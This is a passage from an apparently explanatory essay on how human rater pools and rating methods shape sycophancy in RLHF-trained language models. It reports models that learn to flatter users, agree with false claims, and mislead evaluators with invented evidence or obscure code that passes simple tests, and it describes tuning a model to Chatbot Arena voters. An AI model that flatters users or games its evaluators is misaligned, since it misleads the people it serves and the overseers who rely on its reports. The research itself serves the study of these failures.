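The developer must also decide how many people rate each item. A thousand people giving ten ratings each could cover 10,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs ten times. For training, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one rating per pair so they could cover more pairs. They also drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared set to measure agreement.

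Researchers disagree more about evaluation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, producing nearly 140,000 ratings. The researchers resampled these to simulate many smaller evaluations and checked how often a repeat evaluation would reproduce every significant difference between translation systems. For a fixed number of ratings, rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. The paper also recommends sharing the work equally among raters and giving each rater every system's version of the same document, so that a harsh rater affects all systems alike.

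By contrast, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that five to ten ratings per item were often too few for subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. They fitted simulations to real data sets and tried to detect the difference between an ideal model and a slightly worse one. With 1,000 items, this took at least 25 raters per item when they compared average scores. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items generally helped more than adding raters.

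The total number of ratings need not always be so large. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that for every data set they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates why several raters can help: two comments may both get a majority for "toxic" even though one divides people much more. When measuring sway, a majority vote likewise hides the difference between an answer that 60% of raters prefer and one that 95% prefer.

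These simulations assumed that each rating was independent of those on other items. In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking raters from one item to the next. They again looked for the difference between an ideal model and a worse one, this time with 30% of the worse model's responses altered at random.

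In one data set, the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Tracking individual raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 when the researchers compared the spread of ratings. In another data set, groups of raters each rated batches of 20 social media comments. On the same measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings doubled to 1,000. When the researchers compared majority votes instead, the total rose from 500 to 2,500. When the models differed less (20% of responses altered), majority votes on the chatbot conversations could not reliably tell them apart even with 50,000 ratings. The earlier, smaller budgets had looked adequate because of repeated ratings from the same people.

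Fewer studies vary the size of the whole pool. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages from more than 1,900 people. The ranking of systems stabilized with about 100 to 200 raters, but the scores remained imprecise. With 200 raters and five systems, the average margin of error spanned about 17 points, while the second- and third-placed systems in the full study were less than six points apart. A pool large enough to show which of two very different models is better may therefore be too small to detect a slight advantage gained by swaying raters.

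The number of raters per item can also matter when training a model to predict disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. About ten raters per item were enough for a model to learn roughly how opinion divides, but it took 20 to 50 for a model to learn which items divide people most.

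These results conflict less than they seem to. If items vary more than raters, as in Riley and colleagues' translations, new items are more useful than more ratings of the same items. If the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each item, several people must rate it. To train a reward model on average preferences, a reasonable default is to use many raters, collect one rating for most pairs, and have several raters judge a smaller shared set. Evaluating how well a model can sway raters requires more overlap, because the developer has to see which answers please some raters and not others.

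### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of human raters, trained models on their ratings and then measured sycophancy or any other form of sway. The case for larger pools therefore rests on statistical reasoning and studies of related questions.

The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from comparing existing data sets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and Community Alignment. On average, preferred answers were somewhat more validating than rejected ones, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between data sets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The rater pools range from about 115 people to the users of an open website, but the data sets also differ in their prompts, models, instructions and recruitment, so the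 comparison cannot isolate the effect of pool size.

A direct experiment would train several copies of a model on the same number of ratings for the same prompts, with each copy's ratings coming from 20, 200 or 2,000 people recruited in the same way. Researchers would then test each copy for sycophancy and have new people rate its answers. This would be difficult with existing public data. Twenty of Community Alignment's raters would supply only about 1,300 comparisons, which is very few for training a reward model, and outsiders cannot split Anthropic's data by rater.

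Until someone runs such an experiment, the mathematics can help a developer estimate how much of a pool's average preference is due to which raters happen to be in it. This gives a rough measure of the opportunity for pool-specific influence, but it cannot show whether a model would find and use that opportunity. It does not measure flattery that works on nearly everyone. It also leaves out rater-specific influence, because the calculations concern averages.

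The calculations also hold the quality of the raters constant. A developer who replaces 20 well-trained accountants with 2,000 hurried strangers will average out more individual quirks, but may lose the people who would have noticed the missing cancellations.

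## Weaknesses that most raters share

Those 2,000 strangers would disagree about branding advice, but most would probably enjoy a warm, confident answer, and few would check the arithmetic. Adding more people like them would not remove a weakness that nearly all of them share.

### When raters lean toward agreement

Suppose the baker states the mistake outright: "I've assumed nobody cancels, because people always need bread." The model can now agree with that claim or correct it. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on ratings makes a model agree with such mistaken claims more often.

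Their condition compares two averages. Take the answers that the starting model would give to this prompt, sort them into those that agree with the false claim and those that correct it, and average the reward model's scores within each group. The mean gap is the difference:

Δ = E[r(y) | y agrees] − E[r(y) | y corrects]

Here y is an answer from the starting model, r(y) is its score, and E is the average. Training is "light" when the penalty on drift is heavy enough to keep the model close to where it started. Light training makes agreement more common if Δ is above zero and correction more common if Δ is below zero.

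Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this gap. B is the average, over all such pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that Δ equals B when raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The proof assumes that the preferences of the whole population are known, as if the developer had unlimited ratings from an unlimited number of people, so the gap is not a sampling error. Hiring more raters moves the reward model's gap toward the nonzero value B.

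Real preferences never fit the formula perfectly, but a clear lean still produces a positive gap when the misfit is moderate. Suppose the reward model's predicted percentages are off by two percentage points on average for these pairs, and all the true and predicted percentages lie between 10% and 90%. Then Δ can fall short of B by at most 0.22, so a lean of 0.4 still leaves a positive gap.

Some raters may lean this way because they find a supportive reply kinder, even though they know the claim is wrong. Others may share the misconception and prefer the answer that agrees with them. A larger pool does not help with either problem if the attitude or the mistake is common in the population the raters come from.

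### Why the average is not enough under hard training

Harder training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the averages alone no longer settle the outcome. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the exact rule is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of e^(r/β) within each group, and β is again the weight on the drift penalty. A few answers with unusually high scores can dominate M when β is small. The table uses invented scores and a starting model that agrees with the baker 20% of the time.

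| Scores | Mean gap Δ | Agreement after training, heavy penalty (β = 1) | Agreement after training, light penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers 0.4, correcting answers 0 | +0.4 | 27% | 94% |
| The same, but one correcting answer in 100 scores 1.5 | +0.39 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| Correcting answers 0.4, agreeing answers 0, but one agreeing answer in 100 scores 1.5 | −0.39 | 15% | 99% |

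The first row is the flattery example from earlier. In the second, one correction in 100 is good enough that raters prefer it to agreement three times in four, and a model trained hard learns to give corrections like it and almost never agrees. The third row should worry a developer more. Raters favour correction on average, and cautious training makes the model more honest. But one agreeing answer in 100 is unusually charming, and hard training makes the model give answers like that nearly every time. A developer who checked only whether raters prefer correction on average would miss this danger.

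The results also depend on the starting model. If it agreed with the baker only 1% of the time, the first row would end at 1.5% with the heavy penalty and 37% with the light one. When a model already corrects such claims reliably, training has less agreement to amplify, though enough pressure can still make the model agree often.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has already given. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for training. As they increased the number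 of answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on the others.

So ratings reward correction on most of these prompts and agreement on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, and the reward models may have partly favoured the more encouraging style. The reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), although the share was similar across that range.

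In theory, a developer can remove the amplification without changing the rater pool. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient correction is to subtract β × ln(M(agree)/M(correct)) from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the first row of the table, this comes to 0.4 points. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such answers, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

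### How far people prefer agreement to truth

The best-known evidence that raters favor agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who studied which features of an answer predict people's choice between two answers. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, often enough to matter.

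*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out a limit of the second finding. In the experiments with people, Sharma and colleagues explicitly told the model to deceive. The experiments therefore show that people can fall for deceptive answers, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Wen and colleagues tried to fill that gap by training models without any instruction to mislead and measuring what happened to the people who judged them. They used two tasks:

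- **Reading.** The model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage in front of them, but it ran to about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) on average.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests.

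The raters earned more for correct judgements, but they did not supply the training signal. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

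Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to believe them. The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Raters who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
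| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The raters made an effort with both versions of the model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with each version, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contained contradictions. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests the raters tried.

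The last column shows that most individual raters did worse, not just a gullible few. These were new raters whom the model had had no chance to learn about, so the result is consistent with general influence. If it holds, replacing these raters with others like them would not have helped.

### A serious objection to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to fit a 482-token limit before giving it to the model. By GPT‑4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true.

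The model had no way to find the right answer and no reward for giving it, so it had little to learn except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The answering model and the reward model both received the full passage, and Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 and had to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original study had found almost no change. They also ran a version that kept the other changes but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, as in the original code. Accuracy then hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up. So the full passage accounts for most of the improvement, while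 the change of model or prompt was enough to stop the decline.

The objection is weaker for programming. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task or rerun the human study on either task.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because they wanted to imitate supervision by busy people who cannot check a long article. They said they had never rewarded deception directly, and noted that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poor supervision, but the original paper described its methods as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

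The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The human measurements are still valid, and people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading results are not good evidence that well-run training has this effect. They show what can happen when a reward does not distinguish true answers from false ones, and that the resulting persuasion works on new people. The repaired experiment is also encouraging, since a reward model built from a large crowd's votes helped the model become more accurate once both could see the evidence. In the bakery plan, a rater who sees the summary but not the spreadsheet has the same problem as the original reward model, and using a thousand such raters instead of ten would not fix it.

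### The GPT‑4o update

The failed update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 involved real users and a far larger source of ratings. According to OpenAI's fuller account, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, but OpenAI believed that user feedback had probably amplified this behaviour, because such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

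In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings have this weakness however many people give them. The baker rates the review on the day she reads it, when she is pleased to hear that her plan is sound, and no rating records the cancellations she discovers months later.

OpenAI's tests had the same weakness as its training. In the trial before release, the company looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product, which again largely reflected whether people liked the answers. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have given a more precise measure of how much people liked the answers and made the case for release look even stronger.

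OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. Both steps address the problem. It also promised to let more users try models before release, but this would help only if OpenAI asked them about something other than how pleased they were with the model.

Some of ChatGPT's influence in this case may have been specific to each user, rather than the result of weaknesses that most raters share. Users had often told the model a great deal about themselves, and OpenAI saw signs that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though not that they did so broadly.

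### Tuning models to Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena are a clearer example, since most are strangers who compare two unnamed models on their own prompts. High scores there bring publicity, so developers have good reason to learn what voters like.

Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena's site, where voters compare models head to head. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the openly released version of the model to the site and tightened its rules. Willison also observes that these voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, whatever the quality of the model.

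*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. The researchers argue that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains an unfair advantage. The paper acknowledges that several of them worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

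Part of that advantage is luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good variants had margins like these, the best would by chance score about 20 points too high. The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also points out that this kind of gain disappears as new votes come in.

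The rest of the advantage comes from traits that voters prefer. For example, if one variant uses more bulleted lists and voters like them, its lead will survive any number of new votes. LMArena holds that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both claims are true if voters' preferences are the standard of quality. But if the votes are meant to show which model is more accurate or useful, a gain from formatting is sway, and the votes alone are not enough to tell it from a gain in accuracy or usefulness.

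Developers can also train on what the site reveals about its users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. To test the effect of such data, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from the site, the three versions beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

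The gain was therefore specific to the site's kind of question, but it may not have come from swaying raters. As LMArena points out, an AI judge decided the ArenaHard comparisons, so the experiment did not measure whether the model pleased human voters. A model may also answer prompts better because it has practised on similar ones. In one comparison, 7.3% of the prompts from one month reappeared word for word in the next.

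In its reply, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the site would label the published score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a fixed limit on private variants and a ban on withholding scores. Waiting for new votes is a sensible way to correct lucky scores, but it does little to correct the score of a model tuned to tastes that the next 2,000 voters will share.

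### What size does and does not protect against

Using a small pool does not avoid these weaknesses either. Suppose that people prefer flattery 60% of the time on average, and that individual rates vary as much as they did for branding advice. About 79 in 80 pools of 20 people would show a majority for flattery, as would practically every pool of 2,000. The larger pool measures more accurately what people like, including things they should not reward.

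A larger pool therefore reduces the error from pool-specific influence but does not protect against general influence. If a developer feels reassured by a large pool and trains harder, with a lighter penalty on drift, flattery could even increase.

New raters will not reveal the problem either if they answer the same question under the same conditions, because they will like the flattering review for the same reasons as the people who trained the model. Wen and colleagues could separate approval from correctness only because their tasks had known answers. The same approach works for the bakery plan, where one can compare how many reviews mention the missing cancellations with how many the raters liked.

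## Choosing who rates and what they are asked

Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't remove the weaknesses they share, so a developer might instead hire different raters or ask them a different question. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, comes closest to comparing rater pools. It covers three datasets: Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Raters' preference for validating answers differed widely among the three.

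### Three pools compared

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each data set and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model then placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user (0) to explicitly validating them (6). The main measure is a margin:

margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

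Ties count toward neither side. A margin of zero means that raters chose the more agreeable answer as often as the less agreeable one.

| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | **+10.6 points** | **+8.6 points** | **+1.5 points** |
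| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |
| Who rated | Paid crowdworkers in the role of users | Visitors to a public site | Paid raters in five countries |

The contrast is sharpest for invalid moral claims. Suppose the baker says it is fine to hide likely cancellations from an investor. On such claims, Arena voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

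The Meta researchers suggest that Community Alignment's more representative pool of raters and more varied answers may both help, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects, because the data sets also differ in other ways.

One difference between the data sets is the answers raters could choose from. Arena voters usually compare two different models, whereas Community Alignment's raters chose among four answers, and 70% of the resulting pairs were equally agreeable. These ties can't show whether raters prefer agreeable answers. Among the other pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If Community Alignment's raters had favored agreeable answers as strongly as Arena's voters did, the ties would have limited the overall margin to about 5 points. Ties therefore account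 for a little under half of the difference in margin between Arena and Community Alignment.

The conversations differ too. Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 30% of the Community Alignment examples, 18% of Arena's and 13% of Anthropic's. Arena also has the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement, and raters' preference for validation was generally stronger in conversations with such users. Language matters less, since the margin in Community Alignment's English examples was only 0.7 points.

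The raters also had different tasks. Arena voters pick the answer they personally like. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment's raters may have treated the task as a question about values.

Even within one pool, raters' preferences can reverse with the type of claim, which an overall average obscures. Community Alignment's raters in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, but the less agreeable one by 14.2 points on contested claims that users made about themselves. Each figure is based on fewer than 400 comparisons.

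The margin in Community Alignment stayed small when two other language models did the grading, at 1.5 and 3.4 points. The order of the other two data sets changed with one of these graders, which found a larger margin in Arena than in Anthropic's data. On a stricter measure, which counts only agreement with claims that needed correction, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so the comparison cannot show how much sycophancy training on each pool's ratings would produce.

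### Users or outsiders

Users know what they wanted from an answer, but they also have a stake in being right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how this can affect ratings. They gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of an assistant that differed only in their instructions. Half discussed policy questions with it, and half asked it for feedback on emails they had written.

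The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. When simulated users repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the objective version lower on respect and satisfaction than any other. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails.

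Participants did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. They seem to have penalised resistance more than they rewarded extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users so often. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from its most reliable version. But no outsiders rated the same conversations, so the study cannot show that outsiders would have been fairer.

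Outsiders may lose some of their detachment if a developer asks them to imagine being the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested people in imagined conflicts and in live conversations about their own conflicts. In both settings, the sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right than a non-sycophantic one did, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones, and less willing to repair the relationship. People can therefore be swayed without having a real stake in a conflict. The larger figure does not mean that imagination makes them easier to sway, because the two experiments differed in several ways.

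Using detached raters also has drawbacks. In *Online vs Offline* (2024), people who had talked to four chatbots rated them, and outsiders rated the transcripts. The outsiders barely agreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.05 and 0.11 depending on the question. The participants' ratings showed differences among the chatbots, which also varied with the emotional tone of the conversation, while the outsiders' ratings distinguished only one chatbot from the rest. The differences the outsiders missed may have reflected both real quality and charm.

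There is still no direct comparison of users' and outsiders' ratings of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* relies on outsiders' ratings of conversations and leaves open whether the people in those conversations would respond the same way. It notes that sycophancy may look like appropriate agreement to people who think their own claims make sense. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), researchers collected ratings of the same dialogues from both the users and outsiders. A developer could use this design with sycophantic and critical answers, asking some outsiders to judge as themselves and others as if they were the user.

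Another option is to keep users as raters and warn them about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added warning about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly reduced trust and perceived objectivity. The longer one also lowered ratings of the answers' quality by 0.14 standard deviations.

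Neither banner made people feel less understood or validated, and neither made them detectably less sure they were in the right. A warning might therefore slightly reduce the reward for flattery but leave most of the flattery's effect on the rater. Everyone in this experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether a warned rater would choose a critical answer over a flattering one.

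### Specialists or general raters

Specialists are more likely to notice mistakes such as the missing cancellations, but there is little evidence on whether they are harder to sway. The expert testers who found the GPT‑4o update slightly off are a single encouraging example. But the students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment all had Python experience and still accepted more wrong programs after the model's training. That experiment had no professional programmers for comparison.

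Specialists can also see the same behaviour and value it differently. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counsellors wrote principles to improve AI-simulated patients. Other counsellors compared the patients with and without those principles and found a smaller improvement than the counsellors who wrote them had. This second group often agreed on what the patients did but disagreed about which was better. For example, two of them noticed that one version of a patient resolved its problems too quickly while the other let the listener explore them, yet one of the two preferred the quick version.

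The creators may have been fond of their own work, or they may have understood its aims better. Either explanation is a reason to ask specialists for more than an overall preference. An accountant could record whether the review mentions cancellations and whether the revised forecast is correct before saying which review is better. If two accountants agree on the facts but choose different reviews, the developer can see that they disagree about taste.

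### A representative sample or a screened team

Screening can select raters for effort, skill or opinion, with different effects. For InstructGPT, as Coyne recounts, OpenAI's researchers favoured applicants who agreed with them, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and did not filter them by agreement.

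Selecting raters who agree with the designers makes the pool more like the designers. This could reduce sycophancy if the designers notice and dislike flattery, but if they are susceptible to it themselves, it excludes some of the people who might have caught it. Neither company tested how its selection method affected sycophancy.

A broad pool can still have quality controls. Community Alignment balanced 2,215 of its raters by age, gender and ethnicity within their countries. According to Zhang and colleagues, all its raters went through training, and the researchers used attention tests and had people check raters' written explanations. Such checks can remove careless raters without removing those who disagree with the designers.

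But a representative pool is of little use if the answers it rates are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they wanted answers to reflect. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. With ordinary sampling, on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one that favoured traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised this to 60%.

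The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using either ordinary or deliberately varied answers. Models trained on varied answers beat the originals roughly 70–90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary answers won only about as often as expected by chance. The same AI judge chose the preferred answers throughout, so the improvement came from the variety of answers it had to choose from.

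This experiment was about values, but the same logic applies to sycophancy. If every candidate review praises the bakery plan, even a panel of accountants cannot teach the model to correct the plan. When a user's claim is doubtful, a developer should therefore include at least one answer that challenges it politely, so that raters do not reject the challenge merely for being rude.

### Removing inconsistent raters

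Some ratings may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In the PRISM data, one rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, again out of 100. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

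In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper's main text, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, drawing raters only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the data set has 150 prompts, the headline percentage matches these two counts combined, and removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

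The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as a type of crime, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so someone who carefully separates the mild ones from the dangerous ones could look less reliable than someone who condemns the whole theme. The stricter ratings after filtering are therefore not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

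Asking raters exactly the same question twice is a cleaner test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. These figures are rough because so few people took part, but they suggest that it is better to filter out weak preferences than the people who express them.

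It would also be hard to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues found that education, age, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

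Repeats measure stability, which is not the same as resistance to sway. A rater who picks the flattering review every time will pass perfectly.

### Working conditions that affect everyone

Consistency and agreement checks can also miss a bias that comes from the job itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If so, an overworked team could teach a model to be sycophantic even though its members would prefer franker answers when they were under less strain.

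Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives validating answers a reward about 0.12 higher. Under the idealised training rule used earlier, with a light penalty on drift (β = 0.1), a model that starts out validating in 20% of its answers would end up doing so in about 45%.

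Because the raters share this weakness, hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Neither high agreement among raters nor a test on held-out raters from the same vendor would reveal it.

All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Nobody has yet shown that strain makes raters favour validation when they compare chatbot answers.

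A developer could test the idea using rating records that show when and how long each person worked and how much distressing material they had recently seen. Raters could then judge a fixed set of answers at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a week of difficult material. If the preference for validating answers rose across the group, shorter shifts or a change of tasks would be a better response than a larger pool. The comparison should include raters working under different conditions, because a whole team could already be under strain when the test began.

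### What the ratings are for

The right choice of raters and questions depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority over how the model should behave. The two kinds of evidence call for different raters.

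| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits our policy? | As error, checked against the designers' own ratings |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this correct? | Usually as a sign that someone is mistaken |
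| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of what the developer wants to measure |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be allowed to say this? | As a difference to settle by a fair procedure |

Coyne's framework is a philosophical argument, not an experimental finding, but it helps identify practical mistakes. A developer who wants a community's views should not dismiss people for disagreeing with the designers. A representative sample of people who have never studied medicine is of little use for checking whether a dosage is correct.

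Unclear instructions can mix the roles without anyone intending it. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, their own opinion or the standards of their community. Raters might then answer different questions, and the reward model would average the results.

What counts as sway also depends on the purpose of the ratings. Giving a higher rating for warm praise is an error if raters are checking the bakery forecast, but it may be what the developer wanted to learn if they are choosing the model's tone. Coyne recommends asking separate questions, each with its own raters and its own way of combining their answers.

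For the bakery reviews, accountants with the spreadsheet open could check whether each review identifies the missing cancellations. People trained in the developer's style guide could judge the tone, and small-business owners could say whether they understood the advice. The developer must still decide how much each score counts, which Coyne acknowledges is an unresolved problem for any method. If the developer adds up the scores, a high tone score could offset a charming review's errors. The developer could guard against this by using tone and clarity only to choose among reviews that have passed the accountants' check.

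## What reveals a rater's identity to the model

The accountants in that arrangement check reviews of somebody else's bakery plan. The model's input contains nothing they wrote, so the model can learn what the pool's accountants tend to approve but not which of them will read a given review. If a baker instead submits her own plan and then rates the reply, the model has her writing in its input before it answers.

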